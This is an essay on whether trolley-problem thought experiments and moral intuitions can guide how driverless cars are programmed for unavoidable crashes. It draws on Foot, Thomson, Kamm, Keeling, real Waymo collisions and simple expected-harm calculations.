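# Trolley Problems and Moral Intuitions in the Ethics of Driverless Cars

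## Trolley cases, moral intuitions and the programming question

The main selling point of driverless cars is safety, but they cannot avoid every crash. Nyholm (2018) points out in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* that they are heavy and move fast among pedestrians, cyclists, animals and human drivers, so they cannot always stop in time. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit a woman, who became the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

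Sometimes a driverless car will be unable to prevent a collision but still able to change its path, and the path it takes will determine who gets hurt. An unavoidable-harm case is a traffic situation in which a driverless car will harm, or put at serious risk, at least one person whatever it does. Much of the writing on what a car should do in these situations starts from trolley cases, which are imagined cases with two options and certain outcomes, in which each option harms someone. Philosophers invented trolley cases for a different purpose, decades before anyone thought of applying them to cars.

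### Four cases and a puzzle

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), the British philosopher Philippa Foot examined a doctrine, associated with Catholic moral thought, that a person may sometimes knowingly cause a harm that it would be wrong to aim at. To test it, she imagined a runaway tram whose driver can only choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. Whoever is on the chosen track will die. Foot assumed that we would say "without hesitation" that the driver should steer towards the one. This case is now called Trolley Driver.

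Philippa Foot compared the runaway tram case with one in which a judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent person and having him executed. Most of us find that appalling, though it also trades one life for five. Her two medical examples make the same contrast. To save five patients who each need a fifth of a scarce drug, doctors may withhold it from one who needs all of it, but they may not kill somebody to obtain "spare parts" for others.

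Foot gave the spare parts only a few lines. The best-known version, Transplant, comes from the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who also named the trolley problem. In Thomson (1985), *The Trolley Problem*, a brilliant surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and the fifth needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks whether he would give up his organs, and the man says no. Everyone Thomson asked about this case said that the surgeon may not operate, while everyone she asked about Trolley Driver said that the driver may turn the trolley.

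Philosophers wanted to explain why our judgments about such a pair of cases differ. Both agents can act so that one person dies instead of five, so the number of deaths cannot explain the difference, and whatever does explain it may matter morally. Foot proposed the distinction between negative duties not to injure people and positive duties to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The surgeon would injure one person to help five, and our duty not to interfere with people is generally stricter than our duty to aid them. If Foot was right, the doctrine of double effect is mostly unnecessary, and so is the view that the size of the evil must always decide.

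Thomson found a case that Foot's explanation does not fit. In Switch (her own title is Bystander at the Switch), the driver has fainted, and a passer-by sees that he could throw a switch and send the trolley onto the side track, where it will kill one workman. If he does nothing, he lets five die but kills nobody, so by Foot's reasoning he should not throw the switch. Thomson thought that he may, and most people agree with her. In Footbridge, which she called Fat Man, you are standing on a bridge over the track next to a very heavy man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path. Everyone she asked said that you may not push him. Yet in both cases a bystander kills one person to save five from the trolley. Thomson explained the difference by appealing to the rights that the pusher violates, and philosophers have debated rival explanations ever since.

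Strictly speaking, then, the trolley problem is about two cases. In *The Trolley Problem*, a 2023 collection of essays that shares its title with Thomson's article, Lillehammer distinguishes this use of the name from a much looser one, which covers any schematic thought experiment with a few people, a few options and fixed outcomes. The debate about cars has mostly adopted the looser use. Participants usually take a single dilemma and ask for the right answer, whereas Foot and Thomson thought they knew the answers and asked what explained them.

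### Intuitions, general judgments and norms

Foot and Thomson relied on case intuitions, which are immediate moral judgments about particular cases that are not inferred from a principle. Somebody hears about the surgeon, thinks "no, he mustn't", and looks for the reason only afterwards, if at all. A general judgment is a moral judgment about a kind of act or factor, such as the judgment that hair colour is irrelevant to who should be saved. Case intuitions can conflict with general judgments. If people's reactions to trolley cases turned out to vary with the victims' hair colour, few would conclude that hair colour matters.

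A norm is something else again. It is a statement of what ought to be done, as opposed to what people prefer or do. Compare two sentences about Switch:

- Most people judge that the bystander may turn the trolley.
- The bystander may turn the trolley.

A psychologist can check the first sentence by asking enough people, but no number of answers settles the second without a further argument. Thomson's career illustrates the difference. In 1985 she argued that the bystander may turn the trolley, but she later came to deny this, as Lillehammer recounts. Her change of mind did not affect whether the first sentence is true. In the same collection, William FitzPatrick argues that she should have kept her original view, and a poll could not settle that dispute.

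Saying that the driver "may" turn the trolley also means only that he is permitted to, not that he must. Thomson reported that everybody thought turning it was permissible and some thought morality required it, while others denied that it was required and felt uneasy about his turning it at all. A person at a switch can accept a verdict that permits either option, but it gives rather little help to an engineer, who has to specify which one the car will take.

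### The programming question

The programming question is which values a driverless car's decisions should reflect. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, calls this the moral design problem. It covers ordinary driving as well as crashes. When a car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian might step out, for example, how much it brakes depends on how the pedestrian's safety is weighed against other things. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), the transport engineer Noah Goodall makes the general point that even a simple manoeuvre involves accepting some risk and dividing it between people, and he counts both as ethical decisions.

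The question is starkest in a crash, partly because the car's response is decided in advance. Human drivers in an emergency react on the spot, under stress and with little idea of what their car can do at its limits. Goodall (2014) emphasises in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that a driverless car's response follows from logic a programmer wrote months or years earlier. Giving control back to a human at the last second seldom solves the problem, because human reactions are often too slow.

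Goodall's example has since become a standard one. A driverless car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car could

- veer left and go off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving no other vehicle;
- hit the bus head-on, which produces a moderate crash for both vehicles;
- try to squeeze past the bus on the right. If the bus corrects its course, which is unlikely by now, nobody crashes. If it does not, the result is a severe crash for both.

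The car can only predict these outcomes. Goodall writes down what he calls a primitive form of the function that its software might use to compare the paths:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here X is one path with its possible outcomes, s(x) is the severity of outcome x, and P(x | X) is the probability of that outcome if the car takes that path. The software multiplies each severity by its probability, adds the results, and takes the path with the lowest total. The main technical difficulty is estimating the probabilities, while the main moral difficulty is setting s, because somebody has to put deaths, injuries and property damage on one scale.

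The car's choice can depend on whose harm the software counts, even when the physics and probabilities stay the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a severe crash counts as 10 for the people in the car and a moderate one as 5, that any collision with the bus adds 8 for the people aboard it, and that the bus has a one in ten chance of correcting its course. If the software counts only the car's occupants, leaving the bridge scores 10, hitting the bus 5 and squeezing past 9, so the car drives into the bus. If it counts everyone equally, the scores are 10, 13 and 16.2, so the car goes off the bridge.

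Goodall's bridge is not yet a trolley case. Keeling gives four marks of one, as applied to cars:

1. The car must take one of two actions.
2. It knows what the consequences of each will be.
3. Each action distributes benefits and burdens over at least two affected parties.
4. The interests of those parties cannot all be satisfied.

Goodall's version of the bridge case has three options and uncertain outcomes, so it lacks the first two marks of a trolley case. Keeling retells it with only two options, in which the car either brakes and collides with the bus or swerves and hits the side of the bridge. If we also stipulate that everyone knows who will be hurt under each option, the traffic situation becomes a trolley case.

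### How the trolley came to the car

According to Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Frances Kamm, one of the philosophers who did most to develop the trolley literature, imagined a self-driving ambulance as early as 1996. Its makers had to program it either always to get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if that meant hitting pedestrians, or never to do so. In 2009 Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, thinking of driverless trains, suggested that trolley cases might be among the first frontiers of artificial morality. Driverless cars entered the discussion through the press. In November 2012 the New Yorker ran an essay by Gary Marcus about a car on a bridge and an errant school bus with forty children aboard. Boing Boing's *Google's driver-less cars and robot morality* (2012) quoted the essay at once, and Goodall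 adapted his example from it. Lin (2013), a philosopher in California, was soon asking whether a technology that changes who dies on the roads violates anybody's right not to be killed. Nyholm dates the first papers in philosophy and ethics journals to 2014, with legal scholars a few years ahead. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, the psychologists Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) drew up three traffic situations and put dilemmas of this sort to Americans online. The car must kill either several pedestrians or one passer-by in the first situation, one pedestrian or its own passenger in the second, and several pedestrians or its own passenger in the third. A Washington Post headline of the same year described driverless cars as "colliding with the creepy trolley problem". By 2018 the same research group had published the Moral Machine experiment, which collected answers from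 millions of people worldwide.

The trolley comparison also drew early objections. Nyholm and Jilles Smids wrote the first close criticism of it, calling it a "tempting analogy" in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*. Goodall, whose bridge example had done much to spread the comparison, worried in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) that the field would suffer if the public came to think the trolley problem was its only question. Work on the programming question has continued since the wave of headlines passed. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes to put normative ethics into driverless cars through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Such a method can let people's judgments shape a car's behaviour very directly.

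### From a judgment to a line of code

In the first of their studies, Bonnefon and colleagues found that 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Suppose somebody concludes that manufacturers ought to program cars to do so. The finding alone does not get them there. They need four more premises:

1. **The cases are alike.** What is right in an imagined case with two options and certain outcomes is also right on a road, where the car has many options and can only estimate what will follow from each.
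2. **The intuitions are reliable.** When people react to the imagined case, they are responding to what matters morally in it and not to some irrelevant detail of the story.
3. **The surveys measure them.** The answers that participants give are their moral judgments about the case, and not a product of the choices that the researchers offered them.
4. **What people widely judge right is what ought to be programmed.** The step from the majority's judgment to a norm for the machine is a sound one.

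Not everyone who applies trolley cases to driverless cars needs all of these. Keeling argues from Trolley Driver and Transplant that harm cannot be the only thing that matters in a collision. He appeals to what most people find intuitive, but his argument does not require engineers to program whatever the majority prefers. The Moral Machine team has a reason to consult the public even if the public is wrong. If citizens disagree with how driverless cars resolve dilemmas, they may refuse to use them, and the lives that safer cars could have saved would then be lost.

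## Whether judgments about trolley cases carry over to driverless cars

A judgment about a trolley can reach a driverless car most directly through an argument from analogy:

1. A trade-off is wrong in trolley case T.
2. Traffic case S does not differ from T in any morally relevant way.
3. Therefore the trade-off is wrong in S.

Suppose T is Footbridge and S is a case in which a lorry's brakes have failed and it is rolling towards five people on a crossing. An empty driverless car is close enough to shove a small car, with one man in it, into the lorry's path. If it is wrong to push the heavy man off the bridge, and the shove is the same kind of act, carried out with a vehicle, then the driverless car should not shove the small car. An argument of the same form could extend a permission from Switch to a driverless car.

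The argument is valid, so the dispute is about its second premise. One relevant difference between the two cases is enough to make that premise false, and critics of the comparison, including Nyholm and Smids, Goodall and the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, have pointed out many.

### Differences between the track and the road

Some of the differences concern who decides and when. The person on the footbridge decides alone in seconds, while a company decides months ahead, and engineers, lawyers and regulators all have a say. It is hard to see how this could make a wrong push right. Somebody who pushes in a panic may deserve less blame than a company that planned the push, but that doesn't affect whether the push is wrong. Because the company has more time, we can expect more of it, including some thought about how to keep its cars out of such situations.

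Trolley cases usually leave out how people came to be where they are, which can affect who is responsible for the danger. If the man in the small car owned the lorry and had skipped its last brake inspection, many people would feel differently about the shove. A manufacturer may also owe its own passengers something that it does not owe to strangers. The bystander in Switch is safe whatever he does, but a driverless car often has people in it, and some of the hardest road cases involve a trade-off between their safety and that of people outside.

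The cases also differ in risk. We are told that the heavy man's body will stop the trolley, but no driverless car could predict with certainty that the small car would stop the lorry, or that the five people would not jump clear.

Unlike the workmen in trolley cases, road users also adapt to rules. If everyone knew that driverless cars swerve away from groups of pedestrians, groups might step into the road more boldly, and a rule meant for emergencies would then affect how often they occur.

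Finally, a trolley case happens once, while a line of code runs in thousands of cars. Suppose a fleet meets the lorry case again and again, and everybody is equally likely to be any of the six people involved. A rule of shoving cuts each person's chance of dying in such a case from five in six to one in six. Everybody therefore has a reason to want the rule, whereas the heavy man on the bridge has no such reason to want to be pushed. Repetition matters, but it doesn't settle the question, because the same arithmetic would support a national scheme for killing healthy people at random for their organs, and few people who reject Transplant would accept that.

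Most of these differences can change what a car ought to do, and nearly every real traffic case will have at least one of them, so the second premise is almost always false. We could try to make it true by adding to T a careless lorry owner, some passengers and a 40 per cent chance that the five jump clear. But we started from T because we felt sure about it, and we become less sure as it comes to resemble S.

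We can use trolley cases more modestly by carrying over one factor, such as the difference between killing and letting die, rather than a whole verdict, and treating that factor as one consideration among several. Keeling takes this approach and defends it against four arguments that trolley cases are irrelevant to how driverless cars should be programmed.

### "It will not happen"

The argument that Keeling calls the Not Going to Happen Argument runs like this:

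- Trolley cases are relevant to dilemmas in which harm to somebody is unavoidable and the car must distribute it between people whose interests conflict.
- Driverless cars will not encounter such dilemmas.
- So trolley cases are irrelevant to the programming question.

Engineers have argued for a decade that driverless cars rarely or never face trolley cases. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'* (2016) reported that Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's parent company, had seen nothing close to one in millions of automated miles. David Twohig, who has worked for the driverless taxi company Waymo, went further in August 2026. According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, he considers the trolley problem a myth, because in theory a driverless car could never end up in a situation where it cannot prevent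 an accident. The article is sceptical of this. Waymo's co-chief executive is less confident about crashes in general. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) quotes her as saying that the company talks about "when", not "whether", its cars will be involved in fatal crashes.

A crash seven months before Twohig's remarks suggests that his claim is too strong. On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo was driving at 17 mph past a queue of cars near a school in Santa Monica, California, when a nine-year-old girl ran out between two of them. The Waymo braked but hit her, and she walked to the kerb with minor injuries. This account comes from the US accident investigators' preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*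 (2026) puts the speed at impact below 6 mph. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo's computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that models of this kind start the clock when the child comes into view. It was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars about, and he thinks that a careful driver would have slowed down already. Some rough arithmetic supports him. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that can brake from 17 mph to 6 mph in a certain distance could stop completely in that distance from √(17² − 6²), or just under 16 mph. A zone with a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet back. (The sum assumes equally hard braking and a child who appears equally far ahead.)

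By the time she appeared, the crash was unavoidable, though it could quite possibly have been avoided a few seconds earlier. Either way, it was not a trolley case, because only one person was in danger and braking as hard as possible was clearly the right thing to do.

In *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018), Karl Iagnemma, who has led a driverless-car company, listed the conditions for a trolley case on a real road. The driver must see the collision coming early enough to consider other paths, there must be only one other path, that path must lead to another fatal collision, and the driver must still have time to take it. Iagnemma thought this combination "vanishingly unlikely", and even less likely with driverless cars, because they detect more paths and react faster.

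Some real crashes share features with trolley cases. In Phoenix in July 2025, a Waymo met a car coming towards it in its own lane, rather like the bus in Goodall's example. A crash report to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, says that the Waymo braked and at first steered left, and that nobody reported an injury. Drivers also swerve to avoid one collision and end up in another. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a test driver who took control when a car moved towards his lane, swerved right, and hit a motorcyclist. But he had not seen the motorcyclist, so he was not choosing between two people. Waymo's simulation indicated that its software, which was tracking both vehicles, would have slowed down, moved over slightly within its lane and hit neither.

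Another crash shows how harm can pass from one person to another without anything like a fork in the track. In September 2025, a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, slowed to let a pedestrian cross a driveway, and a motorcyclist ran into the back of it, according to another report to NHTSA. The motorcyclist fell into the road, where a second car struck and killed him, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025). Slowing for the pedestrian was surely right, but it carried a small risk for anyone behind, as slowing down always does.

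Himmelreich has a more principled reason for doubting that trolley cases will occur. As Keeling reports it, a car that is going slowly enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to face the dilemma, and a car that is going fast enough to face it is unlikely to have enough control to decide who gets hurt. We can test this with a simple model. Say that the tyres can slow a car, or push it sideways, at up to a = 8 m/s², and that it has to move d = 2 metres sideways to miss something standing in its way. At speed v, the obstacle must be at least this many seconds ahead:

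$$t_{\text{brake}} = \frac{v}{2a} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{steer}} = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{a}}$$

At 20 mph, the car needs 0.56 seconds to avoid the obstacle by braking and 0.71 seconds to avoid it by steering. An obstacle too close to stop for is also too close to steer around, so Himmelreich is right at this speed. The two times are equal at roughly 25 mph. At 50 mph, braking takes 1.4 seconds and steering still takes 0.71, so for about 0.7 seconds the car cannot stop in time but can still steer away. Real cars need a moment to turn and straighten up, which shortens this interval, but there is still some time for a choice on faster roads.

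*ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of whether driving software reacts to sudden hazards, also shows how short these moments are. It inserts obstacles into the paths of cars in two sets of driving data and calculates whether braking at up to 8 m/s² could have prevented a collision. When the obstacle was half a second ahead, braking could not prevent a collision in 22 per cent of the samples from one set and 28 per cent from the other. When the obstacle was further ahead, braking always could. The obstacles were artificial, so these percentages do not measure how often such situations occur in traffic, and the calculation leaves out steering.

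On this evidence, crashes that a car can no longer avoid do occur, and clean choices between victims are at most very rare. Keeling is willing to grant that they never occur at all. He points out that the argument would still need another premise, namely that a kind of case is relevant only if driverless cars will encounter it. To show that this is false, he turns to the ideal gas law:

$$PV = nRT$$

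In Keeling's view, trolley cases are idealised in a similar way to the ideal gas law. That law relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, but we can learn a great deal from the law about how real gases behave. Trolley cases leave out other factors so that we can see how one property of an act affects whether it is permissible.

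The comparison with the ideal gas law makes trolley cases look somewhat better than they are. Scientists have measured real gases, so they know that the law works badly at high pressures and low temperatures. Nobody can take such measurements in ethics, where we can only compare one judgment with others. But Keeling only needs to show that a case can be useful even if it never happens, and that seems right. His reply does not answer Iagnemma's complaint, which is mainly about priorities. About 40,200 Americans died on the roads in 2016, and Iagnemma worries that trolley cases distract regulators from causes like alcohol and texting. A reader can share that worry and still agree with Keeling about what we can learn from trolley cases.

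### The skidding motorcyclist

Keeling's example of what trolley cases teach us starts with a remark by Julian de Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez that the main safety goal for any driver, human or machine, is to avoid harm. He takes this to mean that only harm affects whether the car's act is permissible, which is a strong reading of "main". He argues against that view using two cases, Trolley Driver and Transplant. He also has a case set on a road, for readers who think a surgeon's situation is too unlike a driver's.

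A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians on the pavement. If a nearby driverless car brakes, he will hit and kill them. If the car accelerates into him, it will kill him, but the impact will deflect the skid and the pedestrians will be unharmed. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, since requiring it to kill the motorcyclist would be too demanding. If harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. So it seems to matter whether the car does harm or merely allows it.

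Critics can respond with the Moral Difference Argument, which in its simple version says that trolley cases are of little or no use because they leave out morally relevant features of real collisions, such as who caused the danger. Keeling replies that the features trolley cases do include are still relevant. If killing somebody is morally different from letting him die, it remains different when we also know who caused the danger. And pointing to further relevant features can only weaken a theory on which harm alone matters.

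This reply is good against the theory that only harm matters. It is a weaker reason to build the distinction between killing and letting die into cars, because a factor may matter in one setting and not in another. The philosopher Shelly Kagan made this point in a 1988 article, *The Additive Fallacy*. Killing is usually worse than letting die, but if a man is trying to murder you, killing him in self-defence is not obviously worse than letting him fall into a pit. The motorcyclist case could be similar. Suppose he is skidding because he was racing, and the pedestrians are children waiting for a bus. Some people will then find the car's reasons for not hitting him much weaker. Keeling puts the burden of proof on those who think that a factor works in a radically different way on real roads. That may be a fair starting point, but road cases tend to involve responsibility, which could change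 how much the distinction matters.

### Risk, and what killing should weigh

Nyholm and Smids give a deeper version of the Moral Difference Argument. In a trolley case the agent knows what each act will bring about, but in a car collision the possible outcomes are known only as probabilities. They hold that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about known facts, which might seem to make trolley cases irrelevant to driverless cars.

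Keeling answers with the standard theory of decisions under risk. The car considers a number of possible worlds, ω₁ to ωₙ, such as one in which a pedestrian steps into the road and one in which she does not. It has a degree of belief in each, written cr(ω). Each act leads to some outcome x in each world, and a utility function u gives the moral value of that outcome. The car takes the act with the highest expected utility:

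$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

This is much like Goodall's function for the bridge, but with values instead of severities. Keeling adds that a description of an outcome can include how it came about. A world in which the car kills a man can therefore score worse than one in which it lets him die.

The probabilities in this version of the motorcyclist case are invented. If the car brakes, there is a 60 per cent chance that two pedestrians die. If it accelerates, the pedestrians are safe, but there is a 90 per cent chance that the motorcyclist dies.

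| | Brake | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Expected badness if killing counts double | 1.2 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

If we simply count expected deaths, the car should accelerate, because braking leads to 1.2 and accelerating to 0.9. If killing is twice as bad as letting die, the car should brake. The verdict changes when killing is about a third worse than letting die, since 1.2 ÷ 0.9 is about 1.33. It also depends on the probabilities. If the chance that the two pedestrians die rises to 95 per cent, the weighted total is 1.9 for braking and 1.8 for accelerating, so the car should accelerate even though killing still counts double.

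Trolley cases bear on the weight (the 2 in the bottom row), but not on the 60 and 90 per cent figures, which engineers have to get from sensors, physics and crash data. As Keeling says, there is no point in discussing expected utility until we have settled what utility is.

Judgments about trolley cases are better at showing that killing should count more than letting die than at showing how much more. On the usual judgments, the surgeon in Transplant may not kill one patient to save five, so killing must count more than five times as much as letting die. But the bystander in Switch may turn the trolley, killing one person to save five, so killing can count at most five times as much. No single weight fits both judgments. Either some further factor separates the two cases, perhaps the way the surgeon uses his victim, or one of the judgments is mistaken.

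The orthodox model also leaves a problem about risk that Keeling does not really address. Many people think that some killings are forbidden even when they would save a few more lives. In a trolley case the killing is certain, so the prohibition applies. It is less clear whether it also forbids an act with a 10 per cent chance of killing someone, or one in a million. If it forbids every such act, nobody may drive. If it applies only above some level of risk, we cannot work out that level from trolley cases, because their outcomes are all certain. To this extent Nyholm and Smids are right that risk raises moral questions of its own, including how a car should distribute risk among people on an ordinary trip.

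### Whether a car could follow the answer

The Impossible Deliberation Argument holds that driverless cars, because of how they are engineered, cannot deliberate in the way that answers drawn from trolley cases require. Those answers are explicit rules, which a programmer would have to write into the car's software. Modern driving software relies heavily on neural networks, which learn from data and contain no such rules.

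Keeling concedes that uncertainty defeats one way of using trolley cases. Some philosophers have designed algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted acts. Derek Leben's algorithm compares everyone's chances of survival and picks the act whose worst-off person has the best chance. Suppose that if the car brakes, its passenger has a 90 per cent chance of surviving and a pedestrian has a 30 per cent chance. If it swerves, the passenger has a 50 per cent chance and the pedestrian 95. Leben's algorithm makes the car swerve, because the worst-off person then has a 50 per cent chance instead of 30. But a real car may lack information about how many people are involved, let alone each person's chances.

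The concession does little to weaken Keeling's argument, because he distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which explains what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for deciding what to do. A utilitarian can believe that acts are right because they promote welfare and still advise people to be grateful and kind instead of calculating, if that produces more welfare. In the same way, an account of what matters in a collision can guide the people who design and test a car even if the car's software doesn't apply it. Designers could compare two versions of the software by how often each one leads the car to kill people it could have left unharmed.

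Keeling's example of such a consideration is Frances Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm. Very roughly, it allows an act that kills someone if the event that kills him is the saving of a greater number, and forbids it if his death is merely a means to saving them. It therefore allows turning the trolley in Switch but not pushing the man in Footbridge. The motorcyclist case is harder to classify. The impact that kills him also deflects the skid, which suggests that the principle might allow the car to accelerate. That is compatible with Keeling's view that the car may brake, but if both options are permissible, the designers still have to choose between them.

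Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, takes the engineering objection further. She expects driverless cars to run on a kind of model called a partially observable Markov decision process. The car has only uncertain information about its surroundings, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states of the road, takes an action, observes what follows, updates the probabilities and acts again. Engineers train it with rewards, and it learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Such a car makes a long series of small decisions and never faces a single choice like the one at the switch. Roff writes that "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help". To teach the car an answer to a trolley case, engineers would have to run it through hundreds or thousands of variations and mark one response in each as correct.

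That is a good reason not to expect training to solve a moral dilemma for us, but it is less of an objection to Keeling. Roff herself wants more scrutiny of the engineers who choose the objectives and rewards, and any difference between killing and letting die would be encoded in the reward.

Recent work also suggests that judgments about trolley cases need not be written into a car as explicit rules. *The Ethical Decision Head* uses people's comparisons between outcomes to train a standard type of reward model, which scores outcomes, and then trains a policy to achieve high scores. It presents a utilitarian version, which aims for the fewest casualties, and a Kantian one, which forbids using a person as a mere instrument. The paper evaluates the method on only 200 collision scenarios annotated by people, and its remark that every imminent collision is in some form a trolley problem does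 not fit a crash like the one in Santa Monica. Still, a system trained this way can learn people's judgments about imagined collisions, though it can also learn the annotators' mistakes.

### "It is the wrong question"

In his remaining objection, Himmelreich grants that we may be able to learn from trolley cases what morality requires. But he argues that a successful answer must be broadly accepted, and that an answer based on one set of moral principles is unlikely to be, because people disagree about those principles. In his view, society needs a compromise between people's values, which makes this a problem of social choice.

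Keeling agrees that broad acceptance is necessary but denies that it is sufficient. If society settled on an immoral rule for its cars, there would still be a moral reason to reject that rule. He also doubts that moral arguments put people off as much as Himmelreich suggests, since most people accept laws against theft and murder, which rest partly on moral grounds.

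## Whether intuitions about single cases are reliable evidence

Keeling's argument that harm isn't all that matters rests on the intuitions that the driver may turn the trolley and that the surgeon may not operate. These intuitions are evidence only if the people who have them are responding to something morally important. Decades of work on trolley cases have given philosophers some reason to doubt that.

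### The trolley problem as a paradox

In *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, Königs (2023) treats the trolley problem as a paradox, a set of claims that all look true but cannot all be true. Here, "the trade-off" means killing one person to save several. The set D contains Switch and the cases that people judge like it, and the set D* contains Footbridge and similar cases.

- **P1.** The trade-off is permissible in D.
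- **P2.** The trade-off is impermissible in D*.
- **P3.** So the permissibility of the trade-off is not the same in D as in D*. (From P1 and P2.)
- **P4.** The cases in D and D* do not differ in any morally relevant respect.
- **P5.** If they do not differ in any morally relevant respect, the permissibility of the trade-off is the same in both.
- **P6.** So the permissibility of the trade-off is the same in both. (From P4 and P5.)

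P1 and P2 rest on intuitions about single cases, whereas P4 is a general judgment. No difference between the switch case and the footbridge case seems important enough to make killing permissible in one and wrong in the other. P3 contradicts P6, and P5 is very hard to deny, so we have to give up either P4 or at least one of P1 and P2.

An optimistic solution rejects P4. The optimist has to find the principle that people's intuitions follow and then show that it is plausible in its own right. Even Frances Kamm, who relies on case intuitions more than almost anyone, accepts this second requirement.

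The pessimistic solution is to stop trusting the intuitions behind P1 and P2, on the ground that whatever drives them will probably turn out to be morally irrelevant. P3 then has no support, and the contradiction disappears. P6 remains, but it implies only that Switch and Footbridge are morally equivalent, and leaves open whether both killings are permissible or both are wrong. Some philosophers reject only one of the two intuitions. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene rejects P2, and Thomson eventually rejected P1.

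This way of setting out the problem has the advantage of leaving open whether there is a morally relevant difference. Philosophers have more often asked what the difference is, which assumes that there is one. But P4 also deserves some suspicion, because failing to see a difference is weaker evidence than seeing that there is none. Someone who thinks there is a difference can always reply that we haven't looked hard enough.

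### The search for a relevant difference

The doctrine of double effect, which forbids aiming at a death even as a means to a greater good, seems to fit both cases well. The bystander's plan in Switch would work even better if the workman weren't on the side track, whereas the plan in the footbridge case fails unless the trolley hits the man.

Foot herself produced a counterexample. A doctor can save five patients with a gas, but the gas will seep out and kill somebody who cannot be moved. His death is only a side effect, yet releasing the gas seems wrong. Thomson's bystander case had already shown that Foot's own distinction between killing and letting die forbids too much. In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, from her Tanner Lectures, Kamm (2013) adds that it also permits too much. Suppose a trolley driver can stop the trolley only by pressing a button that topples a man off a bridge onto the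 track. The driver will kill five people if he doesn't kill this one, so by Foot's reasoning he should press the button, but Kamm thinks that doing so is impermissible.

Her own Principle of Permissible Harm avoids both faults by making permissibility depend on how closely the harm is connected to the good. In Switch, the five people's freedom from the trolley consists in its moving away and is not caused by it. That same movement kills the workman, and the principle allows this. It also allows us to swing five people out of the trolley's path on a giant turntable when their arrival in a safe place sets off a rockslide that kills someone, because the good itself leads to the harm. It forbids harm that comes directly from a mere cause of the good. Toppling a man causes the trolley to stop, which saves the five, so the principle forbids the push, and it forbids the gas for the same reason.

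Kamm also gives a counterexample to her own principle. A trolley and a tractor are both heading for the five. If a bystander turns the trolley, it will press a switch that stops the tractor, then kill one person on the side track. Turning the trolley seems permissible. But the tractor still threatens the five when the trolley moves away, so the trolley's moving away is only a cause of their being saved, and the principle as she first states it forbids the turn.

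| Case | Kamm's judgment | Double effect | Killing and letting die | Permissible Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | may | may | may not | may |
| Footbridge | may not | may not | may not | may not |
| Driver stops the trolley with a bomb, and a fragment kills a bystander | may not | may | may | may not |
| Driver topples a man by pressing a button | may not | may not | may | may not |
| Bystander turns the trolley, which then stops the tractor | may | may | may not | may not |

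No column matches all of her judgments. Kamm describes this as normal in such work, where someone proposes a principle, someone else thinks of a case it gets wrong, and the principle has to be amended again. She expects that her own can be repaired. Königs is less hopeful and quotes Guy Kahane's complaint that more than forty years of reflection have failed to produce a principle that fits the cases.

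Revising the principle also makes the optimist's second task harder. Kamm suggests that her principle reflects something deeper. When the trolley turns, one person replaces five as the potential victim, whereas the man who falls from the bridge is subordinated to the people he saves. This is an attractive idea about how we should treat each other, but each clause we add to handle the cases with tractors and turntables makes it less obvious that the principle still expresses it.

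### Thomson changes her mind

Thomson's 2008 solution was that the bystander is not permitted to throw the switch after all, so there is nothing left to explain. Her argument gives the bystander a third option. Besides letting the trolley run into the five or turning it to the right, where it will kill one workman, he can turn it to the left, where he himself is standing.

1. Somebody who wants to do a good deed, and could pay for it himself, may not make another person pay instead. So the bystander may not turn the trolley to the right.
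2. Morality does not require him to give up his life, so he need not turn it to the left.
3. He may therefore let the five die.

In the ordinary version of the case, the bystander can't turn the trolley onto himself. But Thomson thinks that if he wouldn't have done so given the chance, he can't decently regard himself as entitled to turn it on somebody else. Even if he would have, the workman still hasn't agreed to die. Thomson still allows the driver to turn the trolley because, as Foot argued, the driver will kill five people if he doesn't, whereas the bystander would only let them die. On this view, Foot was right all along to distinguish killing from letting die.

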